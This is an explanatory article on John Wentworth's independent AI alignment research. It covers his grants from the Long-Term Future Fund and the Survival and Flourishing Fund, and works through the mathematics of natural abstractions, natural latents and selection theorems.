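# John Wentworth's alignment research and its funding by the Long-Term Future Fund

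## The grants, the stated reasons and the people he works with

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. He is funded by grants and has no post at a university, company or institute. He publishes mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write about reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work. Most of his writing there is on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they model the world, make choices and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much to start that line of research, and people from MIRI appear at several points in the history of his funding.

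Most of the funded work is based on the idea of abstraction, a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and drops the rest. Temperature, for example, summarises the motions of countless molecules, and someone across the room rarely needs to know more about them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that some summaries fit the world so much better than others that many different minds, human and artificial, will converge on similar ones. If that is right, a trained AI will develop concepts much like ours without anyone building them in.

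This matters a great deal for alignment because people have to use human concepts to check what an AI is planning or to give it a goal. Both tasks would be far easier if the AI's own concepts matched human ones. If an AI predicted the world very well using concepts with no human counterpart, people would find little in it that they could understand or direct.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began funding Wentworth's work in 2019. It is a grantmaking fund within EA Funds, which grew out of the effective altruism movement, and it supports work on the long-term future, much of it on AI risk. A small group of managers, most of whom have other jobs in or near the field, decides on applications. For some years they also published their reasons at length, so the case for funding Wentworth is public, at least for the early grants.

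### Five grants

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency | LTFF |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | LTFF |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year of research on applications of natural abstraction | LTFF |
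| Mid-2023 | $200,000 | Agency and natural abstraction | LTFF |

The four grants that the LTFF paid itself come to $445,000, and the private one brings the total to $495,000.

The first grant was for work on embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it and that it therefore cannot model in full. Oliver Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, published a project summary with the award, which described a plan to build a theory based on real-world systems so that feedback would come quickly. The second grant paid for simulations in 2021 to test the theory, and by the fourth grant the stated purpose was applications.

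Unlike the others, the third grant had an open-ended purpose and was paid by a private funder. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that the managers had passed the application on because general research might stray outside what a charity can fund. They added that they meant to make similar grants through EA Funds in future.

None of the five grants has "selection theorems" in its title, although Wentworth proposed that line of work and it makes up a second large part of his programme. Selection theorems are results about what sort of agent a selection process tends to produce. The phrase does appear in the title of an LTFF grant to two other people. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, listed $26,342 for David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi to spend six months on modularity, described there as a subproblem of selection theorems. The fund approved this grant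 in the same month as Wentworth's $180,000 grant. The open-ended grant of late 2021 would have left Wentworth free to work on selection theorems too, but its one-line description doesn't specify a topic.

Wentworth's grant of $50,000 for six months was a rate of $100,000 a year, and his next grant paid $180,000 for a year. That was the largest award in the fund's published table for September 2022; the next largest was $80,000. Nobody explained the figure in print, but Habryka described his general method when writing about another grantee, the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. He started from what industry would pay, took off 30 per cent, and thought that self-employed people should get some 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that method, $180,000 looks like ordinary pay for an experienced technical researcher, so the size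 of the grant doesn't show how promising the managers found the hypothesis.

The timing of the last grant is a little more informative, because it suggests that the managers still rated the work highly when they had less to spend. Money for long-term causes shrank at the end of 2022, and the managers raised their bar for funding. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that the bar rose further, peaking around September 2023, and that the fund accepted 19.3 per cent of applications over those eleven months, about half the rate of the previous period. Wentworth's $200,000 grant came in this period and made up nearly 4 per cent of everything the fund paid out in it.

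### Reasons given before the work

In its payout reports, the LTFF gave reasons for the small grants but not the large ones. Habryka wrote a short paragraph on the $30,000, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, wrote a longer case for the $35,000. The $180,000 appears as one row in a long table of grants, with no rationale. The report covering the $200,000 describes a handful of highlighted grants, not including Wentworth's, and leaves the rest to an online database. About 85 per cent of the LTFF's own money for this research therefore has no rationale in the payout reports. The fund had begun writing less about its grants in general. Applications had roughly doubled, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, and Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, had already warned that most grants would get a single sentence from then on.

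Habryka's case in 2019 rested on how other people had received Wentworth's ideas. Wentworth had attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training programme for prospective alignment researchers, and had proposed research directions there that excited MIRI's staff. Several alignment researchers gave strong testimonials. Wentworth was also posting often on the Alignment Forum and getting substantive replies and praise from leading researchers, which Habryka gave as one of the main reasons for the grant. Habryka did not discuss whether a theory of abstraction was likely to succeed, or whether it would help with alignment if it did. He apologised for the brevity of the whole round's write-ups and promised fuller ones later, so he may have had views on this but lacked the time to write them up.

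Hubinger's case is the fullest that any manager published. It appeared in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), when he was a guest manager, and begins with his own view of the research. His favourite of Wentworth's posts was "Alignment By Default", which argues for a non-negligible chance that human concepts are natural enough for any trained model to use similar ones, and that such a model might turn out aligned without special effort. Hubinger thought that understanding abstraction would help researchers see how models work internally, and that whether the default scenario was true mattered greatly for strategy. He did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own opinion on that scenario very much, but he took the question's relevance as a sign that the work was heading in the right direction.

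Hubinger said he would have backed the grant even if he hadn't found the project exciting. He argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas whose value others do not yet see. This argument has some merit, because a funder's hunch about an unfinished theory is unreliable, and a researcher who must win over each new panel will drift towards projects that panels already like. Hubinger applied the same reasoning in that round to a $3,273 grant for David Reber. He had mixed feelings about the project, but Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, a researcher whose record Hubinger respected.

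University tenure normally follows years of refereed work. Wentworth's first LTFF grant was seventeen months old, and Hubinger's evidence of past quality was posts he had read and thought good. His judgement may well have been sound, but tenure on these terms removes one of the few occasions when a funder would ask whether the earlier work had proved correct, and does so when hardly any of it could have. Habryka set a harder test two years later when he defended funding Turner. He had long been sceptical of Turner's research directions, and supported further grants because the results had persuaded him that he was at least partly wrong. Hubinger already admired Wentworth, and his write-up records no such change of mind.

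The last part of the case was what Hubinger called the outside view, meaning the evidence that remains once one sets aside one's own reading of the research. He reported that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work, and that MIRI researchers were a good group to consult on agent foundations. One of the three opinions in this outside view was therefore his own. Garrabrant and Demski wrote MIRI's best-known account of embedded agency, and few people were better placed to judge whether a new contribution to the subject was competent and original. Their praise is good evidence that Wentworth's work was both. It is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true, or that this sort of theory will help with trained neural networks, since people who have given their careers to agent foundations have largely made up their minds already about whether such theory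 will help.

The other managers agreed with him. Four of the six gave the grant the maximum score, a fifth gave a lower one, and the sixth did not score it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, because they had discussed the applications together and belonged to the same small professional community. The fund had a practice of recusal, though the report's entry on Wentworth mentions none. According to the same report, Hubinger recused himself from the decision on Adam Shimi, an independent researcher he was mentoring, and Adam Gleave recused himself from the decision on a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

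Some of the most useful cautions in that round came from managers writing about other grantees. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because people find it hard to be productive in isolation, and he accepted Shimi partly because Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Another manager, writing about the forecaster Tegan McCaslin but with independent researchers in general in mind, worried most about research that drifts away from the real concerns of its field and ends up with negligible value. The manager also mentioned weak feedback and the difficulty of getting noticed, and recommended sharing unfinished work in public. Wentworth was already doing this on a large scale, so those two dangers hardly apply to him. The worry about drift is harder to dismiss, because lively forum discussion doesn't protect against it if the whole forum has drifted, and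 only results on real systems could answer it.

By the end of 2021 Hubinger was also recommending the $50,000 grant, writing that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him and that Wentworth was experienced enough to be trusted with open-ended research. Bergal listed the grant among the most exciting of the round and referred readers to the earlier write-up. Both managers expressed continued confidence in Wentworth, but neither reported any results from the tools and simulations funded by the spring grant.

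The fund's payout reports contain no later assessment of any of Wentworth's grants, though the managers sometimes reviewed other grants. Linchuan Zhang revisited a $200,000 award to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, and said he had become more confused about its value. Zhang and colleagues reported outcomes for several projects, including a $1,500 computing grant that led to a published benchmark. When a senior researcher disputed their account of some interpretability work, they printed the objection. They followed up on only a small minority of grants this way, so the lack of a review for Wentworth doesn't indicate disappointment. The funding documents therefore show what well-informed people expected of his work, but judging whether they were right requires looking at the research.

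### Apprentices, scholars and a research partner

In the same round as the $50,000 grant, the LTFF paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth in "solving problems-we-don't-understand". Habryka, who evaluated the application, said he had little information about Eziz but made the grant because he was excited about more people working with Wentworth. In Bergal and colleagues, he described Wentworth's research as among the most promising then under way in alignment. The LTFF has published no account of how the apprenticeship turned out.

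Wentworth also became one of the early mentors in MATS, then called SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week session in a shared office in Berkeley. Wentworth and Hubinger were two of its seven mentors at the time. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the grant in Bergal and colleagues, valued the programme because junior researchers had so few other openings. He reported that the vast majority of its fellows described a good experience, but did not break this down by mentor. He also noted that MATS led less naturally into a managed job than an internship would, and that many fellows had gone on to get LTFF grants for independent projects or had continued working with the same mentor.

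By 2023, Wentworth's recommendation was helping other researchers get grants. In March the fund awarded $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues, who had met in MATS and wanted to extend a method for finding a direction inside a language model that tracks whether a statement is true. The manager in charge, Thomas Larsen, found their ideas reasonable but not amazing, and was uneasy that none of them had an established research record. Strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, the lead author of the original method, made him much more enthusiastic. Wentworth himself had needed testimonials to get $30,000 in 2019. Larsen also judged a $50,000 project by Joseph Bloom partly by its value for "retargeting the search", Wentworth's proposal for redirecting an AI's internal goal-seeking process.

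Wentworth's closest collaborator in recent years is David Lorell, who co-wrote much of the work on natural latents, the mathematical form that the hypothesis eventually took. Their funding has come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations largely for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) separately lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell. The total of $488,000 from a single round is more than the LTFF gave Wentworth in four grants over almost four years.

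These figures need care because the SFF uses an unusual process to set them. Each evaluator, called a recommender, enters a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do for a given applicant. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, software simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders in three groups. For Wentworth, the main group contributed $108,000, a group focused on freedom contributed $120,000, and a group focused on fairness contributed nothing. A simulated recommender that averaged all twelve added $30,000. The corresponding amounts for Lorell were $80,000, $110,000, nothing and $40,000.

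Much of this money was paid in advance. Wentworth had already received a "speculation grant" of $200,000 and Lorell one of $130,000. The SFF deducts these from its final recommendations, which left $58,000 and $100,000 to pay. The SFF warns that some recommendations never become grants, and it designs the process to favour applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are lukewarm. No recommender publicly dissented from either entry, though they could have. The SFF publishes the amounts without reasons, so readers can see that somebody was enthusiastic enough to recommend the largest sums in the record but can't find out why.

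Lightcone Infrastructure is the receiving charity for both men, meaning that it takes in donations on behalf of their projects. Lightcone runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote the case for Wentworth's first LTFF grant and cited the reception on the Alignment Forum in support of it. The arrangement is ordinary. Lightcone was also the receiving charity in that round for two unrelated projects, AI Lab Watch and Missing Measures, and a receiving charity does not choose who gets the money.

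The overlap does reduce the number of independent endorsements an outsider should count. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of the SFF's main-group recommenders, lead MIRI, where most of the 2019 and 2021 testimonials came from. The two funders are not fully separate either, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money for the LTFF in the second half of 2023. The long list of grants from apparently different sources therefore reflects the sustained good opinion of a fairly small circle of people who know the subject well and also know one another.

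The funding records show no organisation of Wentworth's own. The LTFF described him in 2021 as an independent researcher, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed Wentworth and Lorell as individuals, with no institute or company. The SFF's 2025 recommendation is the latest on record for Wentworth. The fund planned to announce its next results in autumn 2026, with an estimated $20 million to $40 million to distribute across all applicants.

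## The mathematics of natural abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, which Wentworth set out in 2021 when he announced a project to test it. LessWrong's reference page *Natural Abstraction* reproduces his wording. The first claim is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, so a few numbers can summarize it. The second is that these summaries are exactly the concepts people typically use. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

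One of these claims could be true while another is false. The world might permit small summaries, but different minds might settle on different ones because they need to predict different things. Or most minds might converge while people still use many concepts that suit only people. A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research strategy, objected along these lines that love and humour may be natural only to minds built like human ones. In slides for a talk, Wentworth made the weaker claim that most human concepts fit the pattern. That is easier to believe, but the concepts alignment most needs, such as what people value, might not be among them.

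### From a box of gas to the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's standard physical example is a sealed box of gas. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an error too small to measure soon ruins predictions of their motion. Even a superintelligent observer would have this problem, since nobody can measure a real gas perfectly. But collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. *The Plan* explains that after a short time, the best possible prediction is the standard statistical distribution of molecular speeds given those three quantities.

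The gas example makes a strong case for small summaries. It also makes a fair case for convergence, because only the conserved quantities help a mind predict the gas much later. But a sealed gas is about as favourable an example as physics offers. The hypothesis is also supposed to cover things like cats and contracts, for which nobody has a comparable list of conserved quantities.

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) tried to generalise the example. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. M₀ is the original message, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of successive barriers, each of which screens off everything before it from everything after it. Between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the room, the barriers are layers of air; for the gas, they are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. The mutual information I(M₀;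 Mₙ) measures, in bits, how much one could learn about the original message from barrier n alone.

Each barrier depends on the original only through the barrier before it, so it can't contain more information about the original than its predecessor did:

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that starts finite, never rises and never goes below zero must level off. Once it is close to its final level, each further step can reduce it only slightly. So whatever survives many steps must pass through the later barriers nearly intact, and everything else disappears. If the final level is zero, nothing survives.

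Wentworth then considered a step that loses no information about the original. Two neighbouring barriers must then support the same conclusions about it, so P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of states that can occur together. If fₙ(Mₙ) is the conclusion drawn from barrier n, then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Wentworth calls this kind of equality between quantities computed from neighbouring barriers a deterministic constraint, and conservation of energy is a familiar example.

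The equality need only hold in the limit, as Wentworth illustrated with an example about string. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, making a small independent error each time and throwing away the old pieces. No single length is passed down exactly, but the average length of each generation gets closer and closer to the average of the one before, so information about the original survives indefinitely.

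Leon Lang, who co-wrote the fullest critique of the theory, commented under the post that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological". The constraint that Wentworth proved exists is the whole probability distribution the observer infers for M₀, and the proof doesn't show how to replace it with something like temperature or pressure. Lang's criticism is fair, although the theorem does narrow the search, since looking for quantities that stay equal between neighbouring layers is much easier than computing probabilities over a long chain. But it doesn't show that there are only a few such quantities, as the claim about small summaries requires.

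### Natural latents

By 2023 Wentworth had turned to natural latents, which need neither a chain of barriers nor an infinite distance, and they occupied him and Lorell for most of the next two years. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Take two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separated regions of the gas. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

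- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), for some functions f and g, with probability 1

Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither observable helps predict the other. Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one region reveal almost nothing about another.

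Flipping a coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose the coin's bias, its probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1. Let X₁ be the results of 1,000 flips and X₂ the results of another 1,000. Given the bias, X₁ doesn't help predict X₂, so the bias mediates exactly. Either batch alone also gives an estimate of the bias, with a standard error of about 0.016 for a fair coin and less for an unfair one, so the bias is approximately redundant.

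If the latent variable includes the first flip of the first batch as well as the bias, it still mediates, but redundancy fails because that flip can't be recovered from the second batch. A constant, such as the number 7, can trivially be recovered from either batch, but it fails to mediate because it explains none of the relationship between them. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and a good mediator has to account for all of it.

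These failures show why both conditions are needed. Mediation stops a latent variable from leaving out shared information, while redundancy stops it from including detail specific to one part of the data. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* (2024) shows what follows for two batches of die rolls. The die's bias is both the smallest summary of one batch that keeps everything relevant to the other and the most information that can be calculated from each batch separately.

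The result is only approximate because no finite batch fixes the bias exactly, so the bias has to be rounded. With coarse rounding, both batches nearly always agree on the value, but they remain statistically dependent given that value. Fine rounding fixes this but makes the exact value harder to recover. Longer batches allow finer rounding, and the errors shrink relative to the information the bias carries, but they don't shrink to zero.

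### The translation theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) used the two conditions to ask when one mind's concept must be expressible in another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different internal models but assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable A and Bob's latent variable B each mediate between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that B determines A, whatever B is. They thank the LTFF and the SFF for funding the paper.

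It is enough for A to be natural, and the proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, A = f(X₁) and A = g(X₂). Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) always agree in his model too. Because B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). Both equal A, so A is independent of itself given B.

Only a constant can be independent of itself. Let p be the probability, given B, that A takes some particular value. The probability that f(X₁) and g(X₂) both take that value is p × p by independence, but it is also p, because both equal A. So p = p², and p is 0 or 1. Once B is known, A can take only one value, so B determines A.

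The redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, each observable must therefore determine A on its own.

Real cases are approximate, and here Wentworth and Lorell measure errors by entropy. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once B is known. Let m be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given B, and let r be the most uncertainty about A that either observable leaves. Then:

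H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r

The original proof uses diagrams of dependence between variables. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof using standard inequalities. It splits the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain after also learning X₁, which is at most r because X₁ nearly fixes A. The second is the information that A and X₁ share when B is known. Because X₂ also nearly fixes A, this can exceed the information that X₁ and X₂ share when B is known, which is m, by at most another r.

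Wentworth and Lorell worked through the bound with the same two batches of coin flips. Bob's latent variable is the bias, and Alice's is the median of the first batch, which shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair, and the average uncertainty about the first median given the second batch is 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly, so m is zero and the bound is about 0.12 bits. Alice's median is far from natural because it leaves out most of what the batches share, but her side of the bound depends only on redundancy, and her median is almost redundant.

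The theorem is sound, but its assumptions matter a good deal for Wentworth's intended use. Alice and Bob must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and give them exactly the same probabilities. The theorem has no error term for differences between their probabilities. An AI that predicts some part of the world much better than people do won't share their probabilities for that part, though it may still agree with them about other things.

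A natural latent also doesn't always exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant can be worked out with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Yet the two variables share about half a bit of information, which the constant doesn't explain. Wentworth and Lorell say that many distributions have no natural latent, even approximately.

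Under the theorem, Bob's latent variable can determine Alice's concept even if Bob hasn't formed that concept himself. This happens when he uses X₁ as his latent variable, because he has then only stored the raw data. If two agents both use natural latents over the same observables, however, those latents are equivalent, so minds would converge if they tended to form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, which they have not proved, for expecting this: a mind with limited internal bandwidth should favour the smallest adequate summary, and one with unreliable inputs should track what many inputs agree on.

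### What the 2023 critique asked for

Two and a half years before that paper appeared, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's theory claim by claim in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They discussed the work with him, wrote out full proofs of two of his theorems and divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims. They thought the direction was important, but their main criticism was that the theorems supported much less of the hypothesis than a casual reader would suppose.

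No theorem showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions, or that the summaries were small. Wentworth had written that the claim about small summaries was "now basically proven", but his proofs did not address the number of dimensions, and he later conceded that he had been overexcited. The theorems also did not identify separate concepts. People treat a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature as distinct, but the mathematics did not divide the redundant information into such concepts.

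They also objected to the infinite limits, because most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, which the Telephone Theorem doesn't cover. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Another objection was that the results depended on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but describing the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles can remove that redundancy.

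The deepest objection was that two minds could have identical information about the world while neither could make sense of the other's concepts. Some functions, for example, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Their output contains all the information in the input, yet nobody can recover the input from it. Counting bits alone would not reveal this difference in representation.

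Wentworth had hoped to show that abstractions lead to a simple, standard family of probability distributions, but he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof had failed and that he thought the whole statement was 80 per cent likely to be false. He also told them that the first theorem in his post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. They argued that more formal writing would have exposed such errors sooner, and they worried that no major experiments had appeared almost two years into a project meant to test the hypothesis.

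Natural latents answered several of these objections well. The 2025 theorem has stated assumptions and a complete proof, applies at finite distances, and has an error bound with no hidden constants. It also goes some way towards a theorem about different minds, since it shows when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's model.

The mathematics still depends on how the world is divided into variables, and now assumes that Alice and Bob divide it in the same way. There is still no proof that the summaries are small. The problem of separate concepts is only partly solved, because a natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, and any reversible mixture of a gear's speed and temperature would qualify as well as the pair itself. *The Plan* reports some progress on splitting a summary into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit. It also lists representation among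 the next bottlenecks. Representation is the most serious gap for alignment, because even if the information were guaranteed to be somewhere inside an AI, researchers still wouldn't know how to find or read it.

### The bounty problem

In the 2025 paper, a natural latent is deterministic, meaning that each observable determines its value. Wentworth's earlier *Natural Latents*, a draft from March 2025, used a looser, stochastic definition in which the latent variable Λ may contain randomness of its own. Redundancy then requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds almost no information about Λ.

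A reader's example, which the authors endorsed, shows the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. In the example, a bathroom mirror fogs over at certain temperatures, and a person gets goose pimples at almost exactly the same ones. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are independent, and someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, although neither observation reveals its value. The deterministic version is coarser and records only whether the temperature is in the fogging range.

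Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether every good stochastic latent has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good. If so, they could lose little by using only deterministic latents, which are simpler to work with. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. A second offer in May, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, posed a stronger question about the largest redundant latent, and answering it could settle both questions.

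They closed the first bounty themselves that August with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". Their proof relied on a step from *Resampling conserves redundancy approximately* (2025) that replaces Λ with a fresh random draw based on X₂ alone. The new variable meets one half of the redundancy condition exactly, and they believed they had shown that it nearly meets the other half.

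Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof. The proof dropped a term from an approximation because the term was supposed to vanish as certain probabilities shrank, but in some cases it stays the same size. They produced counterexamples and, with Lorell's help, strengthened them until the error had no upper limit. At one point, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80 per cent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), Lorell publicly acknowledged the error and proved the step for a different measure of distance between probability distributions. The error didn't affect the translation theorem because its proof doesn't use resampling.

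The conjecture remained open after the proof failed. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched by computer for cases in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio of errors they found was about 1.82 for observables with two possible values, and a search with three values found no larger ratio. They took this as moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true, but could not prove it.

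Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and covers any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that some deterministic latent always has a total error at most a fixed multiple of any stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 at first. Contributors have since cut it to 96, shown that it cannot be below 1.948 and proved a version for more than two observables. A stricter form of the conjecture, which requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one it replaces, is false.

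A multiple of 96 is still too large to be much use. If a stochastic latent for the two batches of coin flips had an error of 0.05 bits, the theorem would guarantee a deterministic one with an error of at most 4.8 bits. The batches share only about 3.9 bits in total, so even a constant would have a smaller error than that bound. The numerical searches suggest that the true multiple is close to 2, which would make the result useful in practice. The new proof does not answer the stronger question from May 2025.

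## Selection theorems

Selection theorems describe the minds that evolution, training or a market tends to produce. They are the other large part of Wentworth's programme, alongside his work on natural latents, which concerns the world that minds have to model. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he proposed a search for such theorems. He expected good enough ones to solve most of the hardest parts of alignment, and he thought newcomers could contribute without first reading everything written on the subject.

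Wentworth wanted the theorems to reveal an agent's "type signature", a term from programming. The type signature covers what parts the agent has, such as a goal or a model of the world, and what mathematical object can represent each one. It also covers how the parts connect with one another and with the environment, and how they correspond to the agent's cells or circuits. Any one theorem might settle only a small piece of this.

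A more familiar approach is to list the properties an ideal agent should have and then look for a formalism that fits them. Wentworth accepts ideal agents as a limit that real ones approach. But in episode 15 of AXRP, an interview podcast about research on AI risk, he argued that people get their ideas about the ideal from real agents, and that if a real agent doesn't fit the mathematics, that is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong.

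One of his examples of a real agent was the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Its readings of the sugar level are very noisy, so it has to track the trend over time. It keeps swimming while the level rises, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when the level falls.

Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemical dynamics, with nothing identified as a goal or belief. Wentworth wanted a way to identify goals and beliefs from the chemistry, because people trying to understand a neural network face the same problem.

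### The Kelly rule

Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* collects several selection theorems that were already known under other names. The easiest to work through is the Kelly rule, which applies to people who make a long series of independent bets and can stake any part of their wealth on each. They should choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Wealth multiplies from round to round, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average change in log wealth determines long-run growth.

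Suppose a bettor has a 60 per cent chance of winning each round at even odds. Staking a fraction f multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the average log growth per round is:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The best stake is 20 per cent, which gives growth of about 0.020. Staking 40 per cent gives about −0.002. Over 1,000 rounds with 600 wins, a bettor staking 20 per cent turns $1 into about $560 million, while one staking 40 per cent is left with 9 cents. The second bettor would need at least 652 wins to finish ahead of the first, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand.

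Expected wealth grows faster with the larger stake, at 8 per cent a round against 4 per cent, but only because a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average. In a population with both kinds of bettor, those who follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money.

This result only predicts who will have the money. As Wentworth pointed out, it gives nobody a philosophical reason to care about the logarithm of wealth. It also does not show that the winners have goals, since the rule concerns only the size of their stakes. A machine with no representation of money or odds would do as well here as a mathematician if it always staked 20 per cent.

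The machine would do badly if the odds changed. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, the best stake is 10 per cent, and staking 20 per cent produces no growth. When the odds vary, bettors who adjust their stakes to match therefore do better, and to do this they need some internal way to track the odds.

### Repairing the Good Regulator Theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the much broader claim that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, as a thermostat controls temperature. If the claim were true in the ordinary sense of "model", any process that selected good regulators would select systems that represent their surroundings.

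Wentworth analyzed the proof in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Conant and Ashby's regulator takes the state of the system, S, as input and produces a response, R, that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If the same state could lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always producing the one that was more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. Any randomness left in R doesn't affect the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator has none, which makes R a function of S.

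That is all "model" means in the theorem. A regulator that only copied its input would count as a model of any system, however complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't need to infer the state.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. It receives some data X, stores a summary M, receives more data Y, and then acts. Y determines which of many possible tasks it faces. M must be as small as possible without making any decision worse. If the tasks are varied enough, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first data.

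For example, a forecaster might bet on rain, where X is the morning sky, S is whether it will rain, and Y is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if it does. One sky implies a 60 per cent chance of rain and another implies 70 per cent. If tickets always cost 50 cents, the forecaster should buy under both skies and needn't remember which one appeared. If the price might be 65 cents, the forecaster has to remember, because buying makes sense only under the second sky. If any price is possible, the forecaster has to distinguish every pair of skies that imply different chances of rain. Two skies that imply the same chance always call for the same decision, so distinguishing them would waste memory, and the forecaster stores only the chance of rain.

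Wentworth's version improves on Conant and Ashby's theorem because it shows when a system needs a model and when it can do without one. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) noted that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. Such systems are hard to reconcile with Conant and Ashby's theorem, but Wentworth's version allows for them if they have only one task, as *E. coli* more or less does when it looks for sugar.

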